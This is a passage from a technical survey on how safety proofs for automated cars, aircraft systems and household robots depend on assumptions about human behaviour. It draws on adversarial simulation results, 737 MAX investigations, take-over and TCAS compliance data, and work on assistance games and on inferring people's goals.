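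The first test used a simplified version with five variables, small enough to solve on a grid. In 1,000 trials where the hypothesis held, the belief-space filter had no failures, and the car crossed in 4.7 s on average, compared with 6.3 s for a filter that always guarded against both types. When simulated people could also act like types given a probability as low as 5 percent, the belief-space filter failed in 3.3 percent of trials, while the more cautious filter still had no failures.

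The full example has 18 variables: five for the car, two for the person, two for the belief about the person's type and nine for the belief about where they are going. That is too many for a grid, so neural networks approximate V and the controller, and the proof no longer applies even if the hypothesis holds. Hu reports that in the 1,000 trials against a trained adversary, the belief-space filter was safe in 94.3 percent and finished in 99.8 percent, compared with 77.7 and 37.6 percent for the filter that ignores beliefs.

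Some of the completed runs must have included a failure, since more runs were completed than were safe. *Deception Game* reports the same failure rates and also reports that 94.1 percent of runs finished without a failure for the belief-space filter, compared with 15.4 percent for the other.

Those failure rates belong to an adversary that the simulation kept inside the inferred action bound, so that the Inference Hypothesis was true by construction. Hu and colleagues also tried other opponents:

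| Simulated person | Failures with the belief-space filter | Failures with the filter blind to beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| walks to a goal with some random variation | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| adversary trained without regard to beliefs | 1.0% | 7.4% |
| adversary kept inside the inferred bound | 5.7% | 22.3% |
| same adversary, free to leave the bound | 36.4% | 8.1% |

The belief-space filter is far better in the first three rows but far worse in the last. How much a designer should worry about the last row depends on how often real people do things the robot has just ruled out, which simulations can't measure.

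### How an adversary hides its type

An adversary confined to D̂ can move at the Segway rider's speed only while the robot's belief that it is facing a Segway rider is at least ε. The adversary therefore has a reason to deceive the robot by keeping both types plausible until moving fast would do the most damage.

The robot updates its belief about the person's type by comparing each observed velocity with the average for each type, using a bell curve centred on that average. The pedestrian may walk at up to 2 m/s in either direction, so the average is zero. The Segway rider may ride at up to 8 m/s in one direction only, so the average is 4 m/s. If the two curves have the same width, a velocity of 2 m/s in the rider's direction is equally likely for both types, so observing it does not change the belief. If the person alternates between standing still and moving at 4 m/s in that direction,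 the two changes in belief cancel out.

The trained adversary used this second trick. In one run it alternated between pedestrian and Segway actions for the first 4.4 s, which kept the car's belief about which it was close to even. The car then deliberately steered left. The adversary responded by moving in a direction that only a pedestrian can take, which revealed that it was a pedestrian, and the car turned right and passed in front of it.

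Honest people can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the curves have a standard deviation of 4 m/s and the robot starts with a 50 percent belief in each type. After three observations of a Segway rider standing still at the kerb, the robot's belief that the person is a Segway rider has dropped to 18 percent, and the filter stops guarding against speeds above 2 m/s. If the rider then sets off at 8 m/s, the Inference Hypothesis is false, although the rider did nothing unusual. A different update rule could avoid this mistake, but any rule that learns from past behaviour can be wrong about someone who starts acting differently.

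The filter does not always fail when this happens. In one simulated example, the car initially assigned a 92 percent probability to the person not crossing, and the person later reversed direction towards a goal that the filter had ruled out. The belief was corrected in time for the car to pass safely. A planner that considered only the most likely goal crashed, as did one that permanently discarded unlikely goals.

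Neural predictors can also be manipulated. In a junction scene built from Waymo's driving data, the belief came from a network that predicts 64 possible paths for the other car. An adversarial driver learned to shift those predictions with small changes in steering and acceleration.

### Certifying the filter where inference is reliable

Hu's paper from 2026 aims for a guarantee that needs neither the Inference Hypothesis nor an exact V. It adapts a conformal method for checking neural safety filters. An engineer draws N random starting states from the learned safe set, simulates the filter from each one against a fixed opponent, and counts the failures k. The certified failure rate is the smallest p for which

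Σ (i = 0 to k) C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N − i) ≤ 0.00001

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate were p. The result has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong.

In 20,000 simulated encounters of 10 s each, 438 failed, which certifies the filter as at least 97.34 percent safe. The person left the inferred action bound in 475 encounters, and 338 of these (71 percent) were unsafe, compared with about 0.5 percent of the encounters in which the person stayed within the bound.

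The usual way to raise the certified figure is to require a larger safety value V at the start. This raised the figure to 98.7 percent, but it shrinks the safe set everywhere, including where inference works well. Hu instead trained a classifier on a million simulated encounters to predict from the starting state whether inference would hold for the whole 10 s. The filter may then operate only from states in the safe set that the classifier accepts, which Hu calls the trusted inference region. On test data, the classifier rejected 4.67 percent of starting states and misjudged 0.92 percent.

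A new set of 20,000 encounters from this region had 107 failures, which certifies the filter as 99.21 percent safe. In 101 of those failures, the person had left the inferred bound. The certificate is valid even if the classifier is inaccurate, because failures caused by its mistakes are counted. The classifier also seems to have removed states that were dangerous for other reasons, since failures with correct inference fell from 100 to 6.

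Without the classifier, the filter would have to reject many more encounters to reach the same certified level. But the 99.21 percent figure does not cover the encounters that the classifier rejects, where the robot is most likely to misread the person. In those encounters, the system must either switch to a more conservative filter or hand control to a driver, which requires assumptions about response times.

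### What the certificate depends on

The certificate covers one fixed opponent policy, not every possible person. Hu argues that this choice is still useful because the opponent was trained to exploit the filter, and expects milder behaviour to cause no more failures. That is plausible, but it is based on experience and is not part of the theorem. In the trials of *Deception Game*, the failure rate of a belief-space filter ranged from 0.5 to 36.4 percent depending on the opponent. The certified rate also depends on the mix of starting states, so it does not carry over if real encounters begin in awkward positions more often than the simulated ones did.

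Hu also assumes that the actions of the car and the person do not change the distribution of encounters. This matters little in the simulations, because the filter runs in every test and the count already includes the opponent's responses to it. On a road, people may respond to a bolder car in ways that the simulated opponent never did. Hu acknowledges that the guarantee may then fail, and suggests the conformal methods that allow for people's reactions as a possible extension.

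When inference is poor, Hu suggests falling back on an ordinary filter that ignores beliefs. This works only if the car is still in a state where the ordinary filter can keep it safe. A belief-space filter lets the car do more because it allows states outside the ordinary filter's smaller safe set. For example, it may commit the car to passing someone 5 m from the lane who is inferred to be a pedestrian, although a Segway rider would have to be 12 m away. If doubt about that inference arises only after the car has committed, the ordinary filter has no action left that it can prove safe.

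## What happens when people do not respond as assumed

Many machines in service depend on the assumption that a trained operator will notice a problem and respond correctly within a few seconds, and nobody checks this assumption while the machines run. Accident investigations, driving experiments and radar recordings show how far real operators depart from it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down when it seemed too high relative to the oncoming air.

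Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), lists four assumptions in the company's safety assessment:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
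- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the procedure they had memorised, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor.

The NTSB gives no figure for "immediately". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives four seconds, which Boeing took from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. An international review of the certification found no studies that supported the FAA's figures.

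Based on these assumptions about pilots, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". That class did not require redundant sensors, and MCAS acted on one sensor at a time although the aircraft had two.

Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In simulator tests in 2012, one of its test pilots dealt with the fault in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

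The assessment was an engineering judgement supported by simulator trials, not a machine-checked proof. It still had the same logical form as the theorems in earlier sections: if the pilots respond as assumed, the aircraft does not crash. A theorem prover checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumption, so it would not have revealed that real pilots respond differently.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots made a different mistake when they judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that after two activations with no response from the pilot, the control column became too heavy to move. A formal proof might have exposed this mistake, because the judgement would have had to follow from the equations of motion.

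### What the crews faced

To test pilots' reactions, Boeing made the stabiliser move in the simulator without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. On the real flights, that fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of several procedures to follow first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses.

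MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. On the Indonesian flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation with the trim switches on the control wheel, though only partly for the last few. They did not follow the procedure Boeing had assumed they would.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft, with the same fault, on its previous flight. They countered several activations before the captain switched off the motor, and they landed safely. According to the NTSB, none of the three crews responded in the way Boeing had assumed.

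After the first crash, the FAA tried to make pilots' behaviour match the assumption. It issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told crews to switch off the motor and leave it off. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew switched it off, but the aircraft was already out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight data show the motor responding to the trim switches again about half a minute before impact, which is consistent with the crew having turned it back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

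The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Two would require manufacturers that had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to consider every alert that could accompany a fault, and to reduce the harm when pilots respond differently. One of these applied to the 737 MAX and the other to all other US-certified airliners. A third was to notify regulators abroad. The other four called for tested methods of validating assumptions about pilots, displays that show which action is most urgent, and rules requiring both.

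In November 2020 the FAA let the aircraft fly again with revised software. The new software compares the two sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and never pushes the nose down further than pilots can counter with the column alone. A US law passed the next month requires manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command. The software change is a more reliable remedy than disclosure, because the aircraft's safety now depends less on how quickly pilots diagnose the fault.

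### How long drivers take to take over

The handover algorithm of Li and colleagues needs a response time T, for which they cited driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average take-over times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the warning, or from the hazard if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

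The mean of these averages was 2.72 s, above the top of Li and colleagues' range. The averages ran from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with a long tail on the slow side. Drivers holding a device such as a phone or tablet averaged 3.61 s, compared with 2.54 s for the others.

A handover design has to allow for individuals, who vary more than group averages do. The spread within a group grows with its mean. In one experiment with fast reactions the standard deviation was 28 percent of the mean, and in one with very slow reactions it was 47 percent. If one takes 37 percent as typical and assumes a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, the tail looks roughly like this:

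| Driver | Mean | Share slower than 2.5 s | 1 in 100 slower than | 1 in 1,000 slower than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | 2.5 s | 45% | 5.5 s | 7.2 s |
| Holding a device | 3.6 s | 80% | 7.8 s | 10.2 s |

On these illustrative figures, T would have to rise from 5 half-second steps to 16 to cover 99 percent of drivers holding a device, and the car would have to foresee the danger 5.5 seconds earlier.

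The tail of take-over times may be longer on real roads. Only 5 of the 129 experiments used real cars, and volunteers in a simulator expect something to happen. Drivers who took over for a second time in the same experiment were one second faster than on their first, and a driver on the road may go months between take-overs. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that collisions occur in the outlying cases, which averages hide. They add that the meta-analysis covers how soon people took over, not how well they then drove.

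A later review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, found that take-over times were 65 percent shorter with a warning and also shorter in heavier traffic. In Zhang and colleagues' comparisons within experiments, a warning shortened take-over times by 0.58 s on average, but traffic lengthened them by about half a second. Because the reviews disagree on whether traffic lengthens or shortens take-over times, a designer can't derive a reliable T from the traffic conditions alone.

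T also varies with how much warning the driver gets. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers who had 3 s before the car reached its limit took over in 1.14 s on average, and drivers who had 7 s took 3.04 s. The four extra seconds of warning therefore left drivers only about two more seconds to spare. Some of the delay is probably deliberate, since a driver with more time can finish reading a message first.

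### ACAS X and the pilots who follow its advice

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the FAA's successor to TCAS, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It is one of the few safety systems with both a machine-checked proof and good data on whether people respond as the proof assumes. The data come from TCAS, where the pilot's task is the same.

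In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out the positions and speeds from which ACAS X's advice is safe. The system chooses its advice from a table of scores, and checking the table directly would involve at least half a trillion cases. The researchers instead proved that if a pilot follows a piece of advice from within its safe region of positions and speeds, the two aircraft never come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time. In an earlier version of the work, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, they also found cases where the real system's advice conflicted with their theorem, a practical benefit of the proof that does not depend on what pilots do.

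The first proofs assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer removed that assumption by treating the encounter as a worst-case game in which the other pilot moves second. The proof must still assume a limit on the other aircraft's acceleration, because no strategy can escape an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

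ACAS X's specification assumes that the pilot starts responding within 5 s and accelerates vertically at a quarter of the force of gravity (g/4) or more. If the system strengthens its advice, the assumed response is g/3 after 3 s. Suppose a pilot in level flight is told to climb at 1,500 ft per minute, 10.6 s before another aircraft at the same height comes within 500 ft horizontally. A pilot who responds as specified gains 100 ft by then, just enough. One who starts after 8 s instead of 5 gains only 26 ft.

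Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, checked real responses against the same standard in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*. They used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. For each instruction still active after 8 s, they compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed a pilot could have reached after a 5 s delay and 3 s of acceleration at g/4, with a tolerance of 300 ft per minute in the pilot's favour.

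| Instruction | Number | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 29% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| All, including "level off" | 894 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

The proofs permit a stronger response than the minimum, so pilots who responded excessively may also have satisfied the assumption. Even so, only about a third of pilots told to climb satisfied it. Pilots in level flight did worst. Of the 22 told to climb, 2 did so correctly, and none of the 16 told to descend did.

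In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the federations of pilots and air traffic controllers reported more alarming figures from an earlier edition, in which pilots followed 38 percent of instructions correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34 percent of cases. That edition's method could count an aircraft as going the wrong way just because it was descending when told to climb and had not yet reversed. The later method counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed changes in the wrong direction, which happened in only 1 percent of cases. This is fairer to the pilots, but 41 percent of responses were still too weak, absent or opposite.

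Although pilots complied poorly in 41 percent of these encounters, most ended with ample separation. The study did not examine why pilots failed to comply. In the few close encounters, however, the response seemed to matter. Two pilots who followed an instruction to climb passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 625 ft, while 17 who did not respond averaged 297 ft, and one of them passed with 24 ft. In 84 percent of encounters only one aircraft received an instruction, so the other pilot often can't compensate when the first doesn't respond.

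One remedy is to have the autopilot, rather than the pilot, fly the manoeuvre, so that engineers can measure and guarantee the delay and acceleration. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* recommends a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot for this purpose, and another that helps to prevent unnecessary alerts.

### People adapt to safe machines

The assumptions above could fail even if people's behaviour never changed. A machine's good record can also change how people behave around it.

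TCAS provides a likely example. It often issues a "level off" instruction when one aircraft is climbing and another descending quickly towards heights 1,000 ft apart, where both crews already intend to level off. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots delay their response until they reach the height air traffic control assigned. In their data, 35 of 66 pilots who responded too weakly to one kind of level-off instruction at 8 s were following it correctly by 12 s. If pilots have learned that these instructions are usually unnecessary, waiting is reasonable on most flights but wrong when the other aircraft does not level off.

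Supervising an automated car has the same problem. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking down towards a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Investigators named complacency about automation as a factor. When an automated system very rarely needs help, its operator has little reason to keep watching.

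The take-over experiments measured how much such inattention delays drivers. Within the same experiments, holding a device added 1.33 s to the average take-over time, and having closed eyes beforehand added 1.19 s. The experimenters assigned these conditions, so the figures do not measure how often drivers would choose them. Drivers of cars that required them to monitor the road took over in 2.14 s on average, and drivers of more highly automated cars took 2.80 s. These two averages come from different experiments, so part of the gap may be due to differences in the tasks and the time available.

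Other road users may adapt too. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an automated car travelling at 20 m/s behind another car needs a gap of 56.5 m if the car ahead might brake at 8 m/s². If a 5 m car merges into the middle of that gap, it leaves about 26 m in front of the automated car, which then has to drop back by 31 m. Driving 2 m/s slower, it takes about 15 s to do this. If drivers learn that the automated car always yields, and cut in more often than every 15 s, it will never recover its gap and will keep slowing down.

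In that example, the safety proof still holds as long as the other drivers stay within their braking limit and don't merge recklessly, but the car makes less progress. The same happens when pedestrians learn that a car always stops for them, if the proof assumes only a physical limit on their speed.

If a proof's bound on human behaviour describes habits, its guarantee may no longer hold once people adapt to the machine. For example, people may no longer obey the road code once they trust cars to stop. A designer who relies on a habit therefore has to keep measuring it after the machine is in use.

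### When monitoring comes too late

A natural reply is that the machine can watch for violations and switch to a more cautious controller when it sees one. Whether this works depends on time. Suppose a person breaks the assumption, and failure becomes unavoidable t seconds later unless the machine acts. The monitor prevents the failure only if

detection time + time to start the fallback policy ≤ t

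In the first 737 MAX crash, the crew countered MCAS repeatedly over six minutes, a clear sign that they wanted something else and had not followed the expected procedure. The two angle-of-attack sensors also disagreed by about 20 degrees throughout the flight. A monitor on either the crew's inputs or the sensor disagreement could have shut MCAS down long before the crash.

For the pedestrian in the opening example, t can be zero. If a person 5 m from the lane starts to sprint just after the car has committed to passing them, the car can neither stop nor clear the crossing point in time. Even if a perfect sensor detected the violation at once, the car would have no safe action left.

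Braking would still reduce the harm. If the car braked after 0.1 s, it would reach the crossing point at about 3 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

Monitoring can preserve the guarantee only if the machine is still in the safe set for whatever the person may do next, and stays there until the monitor reacts. The same condition applies to falling back from a belief-space filter. A machine that always keeps enough distance to meet this condition loses some of the freedom that the narrow assumption allowed.

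A missing response is harder to detect than a wrong one, because a monitor cannot tell that a driver has failed to respond within T seconds until T seconds have passed. The designer therefore has to reserve time for a fallback after the deadline. At 20 m/s, with braking at 4 m/s², a car needs 50 m to stop. If it waits 2.5 s for the driver before braking, it needs 100 m of clear road. With that reserve, and provided that stopping in the lane is itself safe, the car avoids hitting what is ahead even if the driver never responds. T then affects only how often the car stops by itself, so the safety proof does not depend on an uncertain estimate of how quickly drivers respond.

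The same calculation applies to aircraft. Of the pilots who had responded too weakly or not at all 8 s after a climb instruction, 59 still had an active instruction at 12 s, and only 3 of them were following it. A missing response at 8 s is therefore a good reason for an autopilot to take over. But an aircraft in level flight that starts to climb at 8 s does not gain 100 ft until 13.6 s after the instruction. In the encounter with 10.6 s to spare, that is 3 s too late, so the system would have to issue its instruction 3 s earlier to leave time for the check.

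Designers can also watch for signs that come before a violation. If a camera detects a phone in the driver's hand, the car could ask the driver to take over sooner, or slow down before any danger arises. This makes good use of the evidence on take-over times, but the link between a phone and a slow response is statistical. Detecting the phone improves the estimate of T for that driver but doesn't set an upper limit, so the car still needs its fallback.

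## Safety when the person's objective is unknown

In almost every example so far, the designer could write down the failure set without asking anyone what they wanted. A collision is harmful whatever the pedestrian was trying to do, so a proof that the car avoids one can ignore the pedestrian's goals. Other harms depend on what the person wants. A household robot that throws out a stack of old newspapers might please one owner but destroy another's collection.

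Let θ be what the owner wants and F(θ) the set of states that count as harm to that owner. Until θ is fixed, the requirement "the robot never enters F(θ)" doesn't specify which states to avoid. The designer could require the robot to avoid F(θ) for every possible θ, but almost any change might be objectionable to some possible owner, so the robot could do almost nothing. If one possible owner counts clearing the table as harm and another counts leaving it uncleared as harm, no behaviour is safe for both.

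### Fixed safety rules and an estimated task

One approach is to apply the proof only to harms that don't depend on θ, and treat the person's wishes as a task to learn. Ahlberg and Dimarogonas do this in *Mixed-Initiative Control Synthesis*. A person and an automatic controller steer one robot together, each with a task unknown to the other. The designer writes the tasks in a temporal logic with deadlines, which can require the robot to reach a region within 15 time units, for example. Safety rules are hard constraints, while the two tasks are soft constraints that the robot may violate, but as little as possible.

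The robot's motors receive the controller's input plus κ times the person's input. κ depends on the distance to the nearest state from which the robot could no longer keep its safety rules. It is 0 within a chosen distance of such a state, 1 beyond a second, larger distance, and rises smoothly in between. If the two distances are 0.5 m and 1.5 m, κ is about 0.06 at 0.75 m and 0.5 at 1 m. The person therefore cannot steer the robot into a forbidden region. When they steer it off its planned path, the controller searches for the least-violating path from the new position.

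The controller estimates the person's task from these interventions. It assumes that people stop steering once their task is complete, so the last region they steered the robot into must have been one of their goals. After each run, it adds that region to its estimate, with the arrival time as the deadline, and makes a new plan. If the person has k goals, the plan covers all of them after at most k runs.

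In the simulated example, the robot moves on a grid of 42 cells, one cell per time unit, and must avoid two regions. The person wants to visit four others:

| Region | Person's deadline | Estimated deadline | When the controller learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 3 | 2 | third run |
| g2 | 5 | none | never |
| g3 | 15 | 16 | first run |
| g4 | 20 | 15 | second run |

The controller never had to learn g2 because its own task already included it. By the fourth run, the person no longer intervened. The estimate for g3 is one unit too late because the person arrived late in the first run, so a plan that meets the estimate can still miss the real deadline.

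The main strength of this design is that its safety guarantee does not depend on the estimate. The guarantee about the task requires much stronger assumptions, that the person wants only to visit regions by certain times and steers only for that purpose. If someone steers round a freshly washed floor, the algorithm may record the region beyond it as a goal, and it cannot record the wish to keep off the floor. A person also cannot remove a goal by steering. Ahlberg and Dimarogonas leave tests on a real robot to future work.

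*Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks* (2018) describes an earlier controller of this kind, which learns only one number about the operator, the weight they give to the soft task relative to the cost of control. Even then, several values of the weight can be consistent with the same path.

### Asking before changing anything

If a side effect such as a wet floor matters in itself, the robot has to find out which side effects the person minds. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The robot sorts them into free features, which it may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until the person says otherwise. A linear program then finds the best plan that never changes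 a locked or unknown feature.

In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch across a building. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The others go through a closed door, and two of them also involve moving a box. Asking about everything would tire the user, so the robot first discards features that no best plan would change, such as the position of a third box that is not in the way. It then asks one question about at most k of the remaining features. It chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most it could lose, whatever the user wants, by not asking a different question of the same size.

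That method improves on a safe plan the robot already has. A robot without one must question the user until it finds a safe plan or can prove that none exists. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, try to minimise the expected number of questions. One of their examples has three relevant features, which can stand for a door, a box and a carpet. Both routes to the switch go through the door, then one moves the box and the other dirties the carpet. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 that the user allows it to go through the door, 0.6 that the user allows it to move the box, and 0.6 that the user allows it to dirty the carpet.

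Suppose it asks about the door first. Half the time the answer is no, which rules out both routes after one question. Otherwise it asks about the box, and only if the user refuses that does it ask about the carpet. The expected number of questions is

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.7

A robot that first asks whether it may move the box, the question most likely to get a yes, needs 2.24 questions on average, because it often gets permission and then learns that the door must stay shut.

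The best first question depends on how likely the user is to allow each change. If the user allows the door with probability 0.9 but the box and the carpet with only 0.1 each, starting with the door takes 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the box takes 2.09, because two refusals then usually show that the task is impossible. Finding the exact optimum takes time exponential in the number of relevant features, so Zhang, Durfee and Singh use rules that favour questions likely to show whether the task is possible. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, these rules needed nearly as few questions as the optimum. A poor choice of question can waste the user's time but can't cause harm, because the robot changes only what the user has allowed it to change.

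The guarantee that the robot never changes a feature without permission assumes that the robot's model of its actions is correct, that the features include everything the user cares about, and that the user's answers match their wishes. The second assumption is the hardest to check. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) discusses a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it because its model doesn't include that effect. A robot cannot ask about a harm that is missing from its model. The paper's alternatives are to learn from the user's feedback or to have someone change the environment, for instance by moving the rug.

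### The assistance game

Both of these approaches keep the proof and limit what the robot may do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead make the person's objective the robot's objective. They define a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the two players' actions. Only the human observes θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ, which the human also knows, and updates it from what the human does.

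"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves three results about a game in which a human and a robot share a reward, but only the human knows its parameters, θ. First, finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a decision problem for one agent that cannot see θ, so the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. This makes the problem much easier than a general game with hidden information, though still hard. Second, if the robot first watches the human and then acts alone, its best strategy is to maximise the reward for the average θ under its belief. Third, a human who does the task well is not always the best teacher.

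The example of the third result is about making paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, their items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that expects to be taught infers that θ is near 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

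To interpret the human's actions correctly, the robot has to know that the human is teaching. If the human chooses one of each item, the preference parameter θ is exactly 0.5 if the human is only working, but could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.55 if the human is playing the best joint strategy. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's entire strategy.

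None of these theorems is a safety proof. Suppose a robot that cannot ask its owner believes with probability 0.9 that the owner wants the newspapers gone. Throwing them out is worth 1 if that is right and −5 if it is wrong, and leaving them is worth 0. Throwing them out has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the robot does it, and one owner in ten loses something they wanted. If the robot could ask first, it would do so as long as asking subtracted less than 0.5 from the value of the outcome. The game therefore gives the robot a reason to ask only when asking raises the expected value, whereas the querying method always requires permission.

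Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not prove that the robot learns the right θ, the parameter that defines the person's objective. They describe machines that "provably converge to the right purpose" as an aspiration. Their best pair of strategies requires the person and the robot to coordinate perfectly in advance, which they call clearly infeasible in reality. If the robot's initial belief gives the true θ zero probability, no observation can raise that probability.

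Later work has dealt mainly with scale and learning. Earlier studies had about ten possible objectives, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles an environment with around 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a game repeated over many rounds. It bounds how far the pair's total reward can fall below a fixed fraction of the best joint strategy's total. This guarantee holds only if the human also follows the algorithm, and because it covers only the total, it does not rule out a few very bad rounds.

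### Behaviour does not determine goals

A more basic problem with learning θ from behaviour is that behaviour reflects a person's biases and mistakes as well as their objective. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

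Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because p can be the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any goal. If an owner never throws out the newspapers, at least three explanations fit equally well:

| What the owner wants | How the owner acts | Should the robot throw them out? |
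|---|---|---|
| to keep them | sensibly | no |
| to be rid of them | always against their own wishes | yes |
| neither | from habit | it does not matter |

Watching the owner for longer, or in other rooms, may not help, because each explanation can also account for the new observations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, fails too. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour and takes hardly any extra description, so simplicity can't identify the goal. They also conjecture, from informal arguments, that explanations such as "acts from habit" are among the simplest of all, whereas a realistic account has to list many human biases in detail.

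To infer goals, a designer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that no observation of behaviour can supply. The Boltzmann model is one. Even a correct planner leaves some ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, without prior restrictions on rewards, adding

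β · (expected h at the next state) − h(current state)

to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged for any function h, where β is the weight on future rewards.

### What this means for action bounds

Several of the filters described earlier derive a bound on a person's actions from a guess about where the person is going. Their collision proofs can hold even if nobody can identify goals from behaviour, because they need only a correct set of possible actions. The explanations in the table differ on what the owner wants but lead to the same predictions of what the owner will do. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even though they assume that the observer already predicts the person's actions perfectly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly distinguish imitating behaviour, for which a wrong reward is acceptable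 as long as it helps, from learning a person's preferences, which requires the right one.

A bound on a person's behaviour that is fitted to recordings is sound for situations like those recorded, but it can fail in others because different objectives can explain the same recordings. Suppose a man stays at the kerb whenever a car comes, and in every recording the car keeps its speed. He may be waiting for a bus, or he may want to cross but be afraid of cars. When an automated car slows down, he stays put if he is waiting for a bus, but if he wants to cross he steps out, which the bound would exclude.

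Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a related result about AI agents that choose optimally according to their own model of the world. In their example, an AI system has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients. An observer who has seen all of its decisions and their results still cannot tell which treatment it would choose for patients whose blood pressure has been changed by a second drug, because two internal models fit the data and lead to opposite choices. The observer can sometimes rule out a decision, and is more likely to do so if the new condition was already common in the data. There is little reason to think that people, who often choose badly, are easier to predict in new situations, though the theorem does not cover them.

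To allow for errors in the learned reward function, Sadigh perturbs it and checks whether the whole system remains safe. The check covers drivers whose reward differs somewhat from the learned one, but still assumes that they approximately maximise it.

In the newspaper example, the failure set depends on whether the owner would mind losing the newspapers. A robot may predict exactly what the owner will do next and still lack this information.

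### Learning how people depart from their goals

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. Their example is a student who allows a month for a paper, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An algorithm that assumes the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

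One study got round the impossibility result by assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. It also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the designer knows the reward in some of the tasks. A neural network then learned how simulated people with various biases plan. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's planning errors reduced performance by far more than the method improved it.

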